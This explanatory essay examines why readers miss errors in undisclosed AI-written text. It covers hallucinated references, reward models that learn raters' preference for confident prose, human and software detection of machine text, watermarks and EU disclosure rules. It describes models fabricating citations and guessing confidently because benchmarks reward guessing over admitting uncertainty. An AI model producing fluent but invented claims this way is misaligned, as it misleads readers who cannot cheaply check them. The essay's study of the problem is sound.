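# Why readers miss flawed reasoning in AI-written text when they do not know a machine wrote it

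## Judging who wrote a text and judging whether it is right

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People use these models to draft business reports, news stories, court filings and scientific papers. A text's provenance is whether a person, a language model or both wrote it. Many AI drafts reach readers with no sign that a machine produced them, and if a model wrote all or most of such a text, it is called undisclosed AI text. Like human writing, it can contain false claims and bad arguments, and readers often accept them.

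Here is an invented example. The firm, the numbers and the reference are all fictional.

> Last spring the company offered its 2,000 employees a voluntary wellness programme of health checks, coaching and exercise classes. Over the next year the 640 who joined cost the health plan $1,150 less per head than those who did not, so the programme saved $736,000. Poor health costs the average mid-sized employer 11.3 per cent of payroll, which makes a saving on this scale hard to ignore. The result also agrees with Halvorsen and Pryce (2019), "Screening Early, Spending Less", who found that such savings grow in the second and third years. We recommend extending the programme to all sites.

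The prose is clear and the multiplication is correct. But the report credits the programme with a difference between people who chose to join and those who chose not to. It also gives a precise figure for the cost of poor health without a source and cites a paper that does not exist.

### What it takes to find each flaw

A reader who thinks to ask who joined the programme can spot the problem with the savings in seconds, from the text alone. People who volunteer for health checks and exercise classes may have been healthier, and cheaper to insure, before the programme began. Checking whether they were requires their medical bills from the year before, which most readers will never see.

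*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports a real trial that randomly assigned 4,834 University of Illinois employees to two groups: 3,300 who could join a two-year wellness programme and 1,534 who could not. In the year before the programme started, the people who later took part already had medical costs $1,384 lower than those who did not, a difference larger than the entire saving in the invented report. A simple comparison of participants with non-participants showed savings in line with earlier observational studies, but analysis based on the random assignment found no significant effect on medical spending, and its 99 per cent confidence interval excluded the figure from the simple comparison. People were making this mistake long before language models could. Most of the earlier evidence came from voluntary participation, and the trial's 95 per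 cent intervals excluded 84 per cent of the effects on spending and absence that 112 earlier studies had reported.

The 11.3 per cent figure is different because readers cannot tell whether it is true just by thinking about the paragraph. They have to look for a survey or study behind it, then check that the study means the same thing by "poor health" and "mid-sized". If they find nothing, they have learned only that the figure lacks support. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that three professional annotators, each checking 1,952 claims against web pages, needed about three minutes per claim. The annotators were given up to ten candidate pages for each claim, so a reader who has to search for sources would presumably take longer. Even at three minutes per claim, checking a report with forty such claims would take two hours.

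Checking a text still costs more than writing it when software does both. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, put the average cost of generating a false article with the model Sonnet 4.5 at 1.38 US cents. Having an AI agent fact-check the article cost an estimated 17.89 cents, about 13 times as much, mostly for web searches.

If a language model had written the report, Halvorsen and Pryce would be a hallucinated citation, which is a reference the model invented to a work that does not exist. A reader can often find the record of a real paper within a minute, but it is hard to know when to stop searching for an invented one, since it might be in a database the reader has not tried or under a slightly different title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education research, called a reference hallucinated only if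 careful, repeated manual searches had failed and it contained details that were verifiably made up. Few readers search that thoroughly. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of the 30 peer reviewers who responded said they do not check references thoroughly.

### Two separate judgements

None of these checks involves asking who wrote the report. The joiners would be self-selected whether a manager or a language model wrote it. Origin detection is judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, while error detection is judging whether its claims and reasoning are right.

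Suppose a reader could tell human from machine writing every time, and used that skill as the only test of quality, accepting whatever people write and rejecting whatever models write. The four possible cases would come out like this:

| | The text is sound | The text is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Accepts it, rightly | Accepts it and misses the flaw |
| A model wrote it | Rejects it, wrongly | Rejects it, rightly, without having found the flaw |

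A reader who can always tell whether a machine wrote a text would judge two of the four correctly. Spotting the self-selection, the missing source and the nonexistent paper doesn't establish whether the author is a person or a machine. Knowing who wrote a text helps in judging its quality if machine text is flawed more or less often than human text, but how much it helps depends entirely on the size of that difference.

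Experiments that ask readers both who wrote a text and whether it is true find that their accuracy differs between the two questions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, had 504 people rate news fragments for origin and for truth. The participants knew from the questions that a machine might have written a fragment, but nobody told them which ones were machine-written. On true fragments from models now several generations old, 44.6 per cent of judgements about origin were correct, compared with 65.8 per cent of judgements about truth. As people worked through more fragments, their accuracy about fake news fell from 71.2 to 60.9 per cent, while their accuracy about origin stayed near 56 per cent. The researchers treat that trend as exploratory, and judging whether a news story is true or fake is a coarser task than finding a bad inference in an argument. Still, fatigue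 seems to have reduced one skill but not the other. The same team, in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), points out that studies with a single real-or-fake question confuse the two judgements, because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is both artificial and accurate.

### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model writes one small piece at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each word that might come next (strictly, each token, which may be a word or part of one). The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

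p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of text. Whether a sentence is true affects this process only indirectly, through what the collection contains.

That is enough to produce good grammar but not reliable facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute the difference to what a model can learn from repetition. The rules of spelling and grammar recur constantly, so a model can learn them. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never. Any of 365 dates would read equally well in a sentence stating that birthday, but 364 of them would be wrong.

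They turn this into a theorem by treating a model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If a pretrained model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, it generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The result also covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

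This account explains invented references less well, because most published papers are mentioned in many places. Here Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a test from May 2025 in which the researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different wrong titles, each plausible for a computer scientist in that field, and nothing in the wording would warn a reader who did not already know the answer.

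The models could have declined to answer, but the usual tests discourage that. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score, and developers choose between models partly on these scores. Error rates have fallen a good deal since the early models. The remaining errors are a problem for readers because models write just as fluently when they lack the relevant information.

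After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three parts. First, people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers then use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and replaces people for the rest of the training. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Using a reward model saves money, according to another textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and comparing two answers avoids the inconsistency of asking people for numerical scores.

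A reward model trained this way reproduces its raters' oversights. A rater might, for example, have to choose between the wellness report above and a more cautious version, which warns that the joiners may have been healthier to begin with. If the rater does not think of this self-selection, the confident version may well win, and the reward model will learn to score that kind of writing more highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models pick up the preference. Yet Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Both can be true, because raters can mark down only the falsehoods they recognise.

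### Measuring how well readers catch errors

The miss rate is the share of flawed texts that readers accept as sound (some papers call it the evaluators' false positive rate). The false alarm rate is the share of sound texts that readers reject as flawed. Either rate can be misleading on its own, because a reader who rejects every text has a miss rate of zero.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", combines the two. It measures how well a reader separates flawed from sound texts, apart from any general tendency to trust or doubt:

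d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed texts that the reader rejects, which is one minus the miss rate. The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Four imaginary readers show what the formula does:

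| Reader | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Suspicious | 10% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Skilled | 10% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rejects all machine text, accepts all human text | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The suspicious reader misses far fewer flaws than the trusting one but is no better at telling good texts from bad. A study that reported only miss rates would make the suspicious reader look more skilled. The last row assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts, with half of each flawed. If 60 per cent of the machine texts and 40 per cent of the human ones had flaws, the policy in that row would reach a d′ of about 0.51, half of what the trusting reader achieves by reading the texts.

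Research on fake news often reverses these labels. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a hit is a true headline judged true, and a false alarm is a false headline judged true, which is a miss in the sense used above. Both conventions give the same d′, because z(1 − p) = −z(p), but the hit and false-alarm rates need to be converted before they are compared.

### What knowing the source might change

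Readers may look harder at a claim when they distrust its source, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, tested this with human sources whose jobs the readers could see. Participants read a table of results about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet that drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their odds of reading the table correctly were 2.3 times as high when a chocolate-milk lobbyist defended the product as when he argued against it. The direction of the claim made no difference when the tweet came from a university scientist or a health-insurance spokesperson.

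Every tweet in that experiment was wrong, so it cannot show whether vigilance also leads people to reject correct claims. An older experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez, which Gierth and Bromme review, included both valid and invalid conclusions. People were better at rejecting invalid conclusions from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community, and their accuracy on valid conclusions did not differ significantly. They therefore seemed better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones when the source was the politician, although a replication of the experiment's expert-versus-layman version found an effect only among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

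In the chocolate-milk study, more than 40 per cent of the 507 participants could not correctly identify the source afterwards, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Of the 293 who could, only 43 per cent read the table correctly, on a question with two possible answers. Readers of undisclosed AI text lack a cue that seems to have helped in the lobbyist's case, but most of these 293 people got the table wrong even though they had that cue.

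Readers may miss errors because they don't know the source, or because they are poor at catching errors anyway. Telling them that a machine wrote the text would help distinguish these explanations. If not knowing the source holds them back, their d′ should rise. If they could not have found the flaws in any case, learning the source can make them more suspicious, with fewer misses and more false alarms, but their d′ will not change.

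## How well readers and software can tell that a machine wrote a text

Readers who aren't told whether a person or a machine wrote a text might still work it out from the writing. Researchers usually test this by showing people a mix of human and machine texts and asking which is which, so participants know that a machine wrote some of them. Someone reading a report at work gets no such hint, so these experiments probably overstate how often readers notice machine writing in ordinary life.

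### Untrained readers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 crowdworkers rate five passages each on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, some by people and some by one of two OpenAI models. Participants who saw text from GPT-2 identified the source correctly 57.9 per cent of the time. Those who saw text from its successor, GPT-3, were correct 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The two groups were similarly confident, with about half of the answers in each being "definitely" one or the other.

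The researchers then reviewed 150 of the explanations that the GPT-3 group gave. Nearly twice as many remarks were about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Some participants took a spelling mistake as a sign of a machine, while others took it as a sign of a person. The researchers also tried brief training with 1,170 new participants, but the most successful method, three practice passages with explanations, raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent.

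A larger project, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), also found accuracy close to chance and looked for the reasons. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the text 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for correct answers made no real difference, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

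Yet people weren't guessing at random. They agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, which means that they shared some of the same wrong ideas:

| Feature of the self-description | What readers tended to infer | Who more often wrote such text |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | A machine | A machine |
| Repetition | A machine | A machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | A machine | A person |
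| Long words or unusual word pairs | A machine | A person |
| First-person speech, talk of family | A person | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues also recruited 1,300 other people and asked them only whether the self-descriptions were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule classed a text as machine-written if at least one rater in three had called it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for participants who judged the source directly. Ratings of a text's faults were therefore better evidence of its source than direct guesses. The rule had the advantage of pooling two or three raters per text, and it worked because the models of the time wrote more nonsense than people did, which is a much weaker clue today.

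### People who write with chatbots

The participants in those studies had little experience with machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to label nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words as human-written or machine-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half, matching each title and subtitle.

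Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. They flagged 56.7 per cent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones. The other five, who often wrote or edited with language models, flagged 92.7 per cent of the machine articles and 3.3 per cent of the human ones. When d′ is calculated for telling machine texts from human ones, instead of flawed texts from sound ones, it is about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. Nobody had trained the five or told them which answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had disguised some of the machine articles.

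The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1 per cent of their explanations, noticing words that models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also mentioned sentence patterns like "not only … but also", faultless grammar, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One expert had learned to look at names, which was useful because 63.3 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, featured someone called Emily or Sarah. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine.

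None of these cues concerns whether an article is correct. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be an important cue for their annotators.

It is hard to know how far their skill extends to later models. The newest model in the study was OpenAI's o1-pro, released in December 2024. One of the five experts, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught only 16.7 per cent of o1-pro's articles after catching at least 86.7 per cent in each earlier round. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught 80 per cent of its articles but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human ones in that round. Neither failure showed in the majority vote. Software still finds traces of machine authorship in the prose of 2026 models, so practised readers may be able to find some too, but the telltale words have probably changed.

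Knowing how language models work seems to help people recognize machine-written text less than having spent months correcting it. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used language models. The researchers told one group who had written each research abstract and asked the other group to guess. The people who guessed could not reliably tell the original abstracts from versions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had written or edited, but they were confident in their answers.

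### Learning from feedback

Practice may matter because it shows people when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, with each passage about 100 words long. One passage in each pair was the original author's continuation of a text, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants knew that each pair had one human and one machine passage. They said which passage was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated how sure they were on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen half learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest saw only their total score at the end.

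The group without feedback was right 55.4 per cent of the time, and the group with feedback 65.1 per cent. Both groups found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed more readable as when the machine's did. Feedback reduced that ratio to 3.4, so people partly unlearned the assumption.

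Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and were right less than half the time at the highest confidence level. Those who got feedback were more accurate when they felt more confident. A reader's certainty that a person wrote a text is therefore very weak evidence if the reader has never checked such guesses against the truth.

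It is unclear why feedback worked here but failed in one of Jakesch's experiments. The Czech participants compared two passages side by side, which is easier than judging one alone, and they were mostly young and highly educated. Participants who used AI more often did no better, which seems to conflict with Russell's result. But Russell's experts used models specifically for writing, while Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used them.

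### Suspicion without a prompt

Book reviews show what readers say when nobody has asked them about AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score their complaints. Only 4.4 per cent of the reviews mentioned a suspicion that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI and under 6 per cent in each of the seven other categories, which included gardening and American history.

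Some of these reviewers had good grounds, such as an author who did not seem to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Nobody knows which of the books a machine wrote, so we cannot tell from the reviews how accurate the suspicion was. Dibia also drew on the critical reviews that other customers had voted most helpful, which are not typical. Even in these, reviewers seldom suggested that a machine might be the author.

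### How AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. One family of detectors relies on the fact that language models favour probable words. The detector runs the text through a language model of its own and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. It then combines these into a single number, called perplexity:

perplexity = p(w₁w₂…wₙ)^(−1/n)

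If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means predictable text, and the detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a chosen threshold. This method can make mistakes because people also write predictable prose, especially in set forms such as legal notices, and a newer model may write less predictably. In the test by Russell and colleagues, Binoculars, a detector of this type, caught all of GPT-4o's undisguised articles but only 73.3 per cent of o1-pro's.

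The leading commercial detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine texts to predict whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Pangram, one of these products, splits a text into segments and gives each a probability of being AI-written. It combines these scores into a label for the whole document, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains. Labels usually include "mixed" as well as "human" and "AI".

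It has recently become possible to ask a chatbot, instead of specialised software, whether a machine wrote a text. When someone accused a short-story writer of using AI in May 2026, the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. The accusation did not hold up, and the story later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the method now works. The study gave 72 models the same instructions and the same 860 documents. GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose 55 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94 per cent.

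### How statistical watermarks work

Detectors look for traces that models leave by accident. A statistical watermark is a trace that the model's provider adds on purpose while the text is being written. In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it works like this:

1. Before choosing each token, the program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random-number generator.
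2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes from one position to the next.
3. The program slightly raises the probability of every green token and then picks one as usual. If only a red token makes sense, the model can still use it.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

An author who has never seen the lists will use green tokens at about the rate at which they occur in the vocabulary. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each step. In an ordinary passage of 200 tokens about 100 should then be green, give or take 7. The general test for a text of T tokens, of which G are green, with a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list, is

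z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If 130 of the 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2. Chance alone would produce that many green tokens in fewer than one passage in 50,000.

The watermark test doesn't rely on guesses about what machine prose sounds like, and its false accusation rate can be calculated. It works poorly on short texts and on text where the next word is nearly fixed, such as a quotation, because the model has few chances to favour green tokens. It also works only if the provider adds a watermark, so a text without one might come from a person or from an unwatermarked model. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, write that watermarks did well in simulations but become much less reliable once people edit the text.

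### How accurate detectors are now

A detector can miss machine-written texts or wrongly flag human-written ones. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as machine-written.

Detection software now misses little plain AI-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but tests by other groups broadly agree. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried three commercial detectors on text that models had written from a prompt of a few words, and none missed more than 0.7 per cent of it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The detectors missed far more when the models had imitated a particular author's style. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero,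 another commercial detector, on recent models' output, and both caught all of it.

To measure false accusations, researchers need texts that they can be confident people wrote, and many use writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, for example, used abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015. The counts are very low for two of the three specialised products:

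| Test | Human texts | Texts falsely flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0, Originality.ai 19 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | Pangram 0, Gemini 4 Carbon 1 |

A detector that wrongly flags no human texts in a test may still flag some in later use. One that wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of human texts has about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. By the same reasoning, the upper limit for the error rate on human texts is roughly 0.6 per cent after no mistakes on 495 texts and 0.03 per cent after none on 9,687, so the largest test is by far the most informative.

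Human authorship may also be easier to confirm in old texts than in new ones. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, and it flagged 0.5 per cent. Other general-purpose models flagged up to 5 per cent of the articles that Pangram had classified as human. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 8.9 per cent. Some of those authors surely used AI, but nobody can say how many. The rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6 per cent of those in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or Pangram may wrongly flag their writing because of its long, abstract words, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

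AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one across genres such as news, novels and restaurant reviews. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had error rates near zero, while the open-source detector misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text as machine-written. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the work was done.

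### What a 1 per cent false accusation rate means

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of human-written texts, a large share of its flags can be wrong when few of the texts are machine-written. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports, of which a language model wrote 200. Its detector flags 97 per cent of machine-written texts and 1 per cent of human-written ones. It will flag 194 machine-written reports and 98 human-written ones, so about one in three of the 292 flagged reports will have been written by a person.

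In general, if m is the share of texts that a machine wrote, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false accusation rate,

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + cm]

If machines had written 20 per cent of the reports, only 4 per cent of the flags would be wrong. If they had written the original 2 per cent and the false accusation rate were 3.8 per cent, as Epoch AI found for Originality.ai, about two flags in three would be wrong. If that rate were instead one in 10,000, roughly what Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, the company could expect one false accusation among 195 flags. The best current detectors have therefore largely overcome the base-rate problem for texts that are wholly human or wholly machine-made, provided their error rates are as low on the texts in question.

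### Texts that a person and a model wrote together

Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a machine. Karr and colleagues gave a model only human-written abstracts and asked it to improve the prose. The detector Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of the more recent ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38 per cent and 49 per cent respectively. The researchers presented these edits as a stand-in for the help that many universities allow, though their instructions permitted more rewriting than a grammar check would.

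Those flags are correct as statements about the prose, because a model did change the wording, but they would be wrong as accusations that the author had not done the work. Geng and Poibeau argue that "LLM-generated text" has no consistent definition, and that people should treat a detector's score as a reference and never as decisive. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when scoring Pangram. In their test data, any human text that had passed through a model counted as AI prose, including one set in which the model typically changed 2 per cent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing goes further than that, so its label for a document could differ from the one in the test data without either being wrong.

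Many false accusations also come from the "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled college application essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". GPTZero's false accusation rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" as an accusation and accepted verdicts that GPTZero rated as less certain. An institution that punishes people for "mixed" results is therefore using a test much less reliable than its headline figures.

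For a reader who cares about flawed reasoning, who came up with the argument matters more than who worded it. Desai and colleagues tested separately for the source of a text's ideas, which they defined as its claims, events and organisation. On their 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas 97 per cent of the time, but identifying the source does not show whether the ideas are sound.

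### How often writers disclose AI use

Readers would have less need of detection if writers disclosed their use of AI, but few seem to. *AI use in American newspapers* provides the most direct evidence for the press. The detector Pangram labelled about 9 per cent of some 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure in five.

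These figures rely on an earlier version of Pangram than the one in the 2026 tests. As a check, the researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first 500 as human and 10 of the second 500 as AI or mixed. If GPTZero was right every time, about a fifth of Pangram's clear AI labels were wrong. But GPTZero missed more machine text than Pangram did in the experiments by Karr and colleagues, so at least some of the 108 were probably machine-written articles that GPTZero missed. Even if a fifth of the AI labels were wrong, five disclosures in 100 would still mean that disclosure was uncommon.

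Dibia describes a study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. Some novels with substantial amounts of detected AI text sold well, and none disclosed it. Writers have a reason not to disclose AI use, since readers tend to trust a text less once they know AI was involved.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of the article (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026).

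An organisation that uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, no label is necessary if the text has undergone meaningful human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. When a label is necessary, it must be clear and reach readers no later than their first exposure to the text.

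Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, so that grace period has just ended. In June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling, which Dastra, a compliance-software company, describes as voluntary. A machine-readable mark may help someone who runs the right software, but a person reading the page will not see it.

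The exemption covers a large part of what people read. A newspaper can publish a model-drafted article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it. A consultant's report to a single client would presumably fall outside the rule altogether, because its purpose is not to inform the public. European readers therefore can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the text. At most, they can infer that someone was supposed to have checked it, and how well this protects them depends on that person's ability to find the errors.

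## Why polished prose has stopped being a sign of careful work

A reader who doesn't know who wrote a report, and has no time to check it, still has to decide how far to trust it. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists what people consider when they judge whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they already know, is coherent and sounds plausible, has evidence behind it, is accepted by other people, and comes from a credible source. With undisclosed AI text, the reader can't assess the source, and looking up the evidence takes minutes per claim. That leaves coherence and how plausible the text sounds, and language models are very good at both.

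Judging work by its prose used to be a reasonable shortcut, if a rough one. It worked because good prose took effort.

### Why a sign of quality has to be costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn something from a qualification when every applicant wants to look able. The qualification has to cost less able people more. Then only the abler ones find it worth getting, and an employer can treat it as evidence of ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply the same logic to writing. A polished text separates careful writers from careless ones if

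cost to a careful writer < benefit of being trusted < cost to a careless writer

Suppose two analysts each owe a client a report, and each would spend up to ten hours writing to earn the client's trust. One has done the analysis properly and needs five hours to write it up clearly. The other has skipped most of it and would need twenty hours to write a report that reads as well, because it is hard to write a clear account of an argument you don't have. Only the first analyst will write a clear report. Once a language model can write either report in ten minutes, both analysts will hand in clear prose, and the client can no longer tell from the writing which of them did the analysis properly.

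### Ease of reading and judged truth

Style may also sway readers who never think about a writer's effort. Many psychologists believe that people take the ease of reading a text, called processing fluency, as a sign that it is true.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true at chance level. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

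The effect of legibility on belief may be even smaller. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies and found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth, although participants read high-contrast statements faster. When they pooled their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. Repeating a statement has a larger and better-established effect on whether people believe it.

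Even if easy reading makes people careless, making text harder to read probably doesn't make them reason better. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A hard-to-read font helped participants notice the error, but it also reduced correct answers to questions without errors, so it seems to have increased suspicion more than skill. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled a famous experiment on hard-to-read print with 16 attempts to replicate it, and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Printing the wellness report in a hard-to-read font would probably not help anyone spot the self-selection.

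Some psychologists think people learn to associate ease with truth because true statements are generally easier to take in. *Truth feels easy* tested that assumption in five experiments with 712 participants, who judged true statements easier to read than false ones. But the participants already knew which statements were true, so the experiments don't establish that an unfamiliar truth reads more easily than an unfamiliar falsehood, which is what matters to someone reading a report on a new subject.

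People can partly unlearn the association between ease and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught participants to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, and found this harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. What participants learned about colour contrast did not carry over to repetition. A reader who has learned to distrust one source of ease may therefore still trust another.

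These experiments give only weak support to the idea that good prose makes false claims more believable, because none of them was about machine-written text and the colour of a sentence is very different from the quality of a paragraph. If good prose does have this effect, false claims in machine-written text should be more believable, since the Czech readers in the study by Milička and colleagues usually found the machine text the more readable of two passages.

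### Scientific papers before and after ChatGPT

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studies real prose. It uses 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from the repositories arXiv (1.2 million, mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), SSRN (676,000, social sciences, law and humanities) and bioRxiv (221,000, biology). The comparison of style with quality uses only the papers from 2023 onwards, about 264,000.

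The researchers had to infer which authors had used a language model, and did so from the words in each abstract:

1. From each repository they sampled 2,000 papers a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and recorded how often each word appeared in the abstracts.
2. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrite those abstracts, and recorded the word frequencies again.
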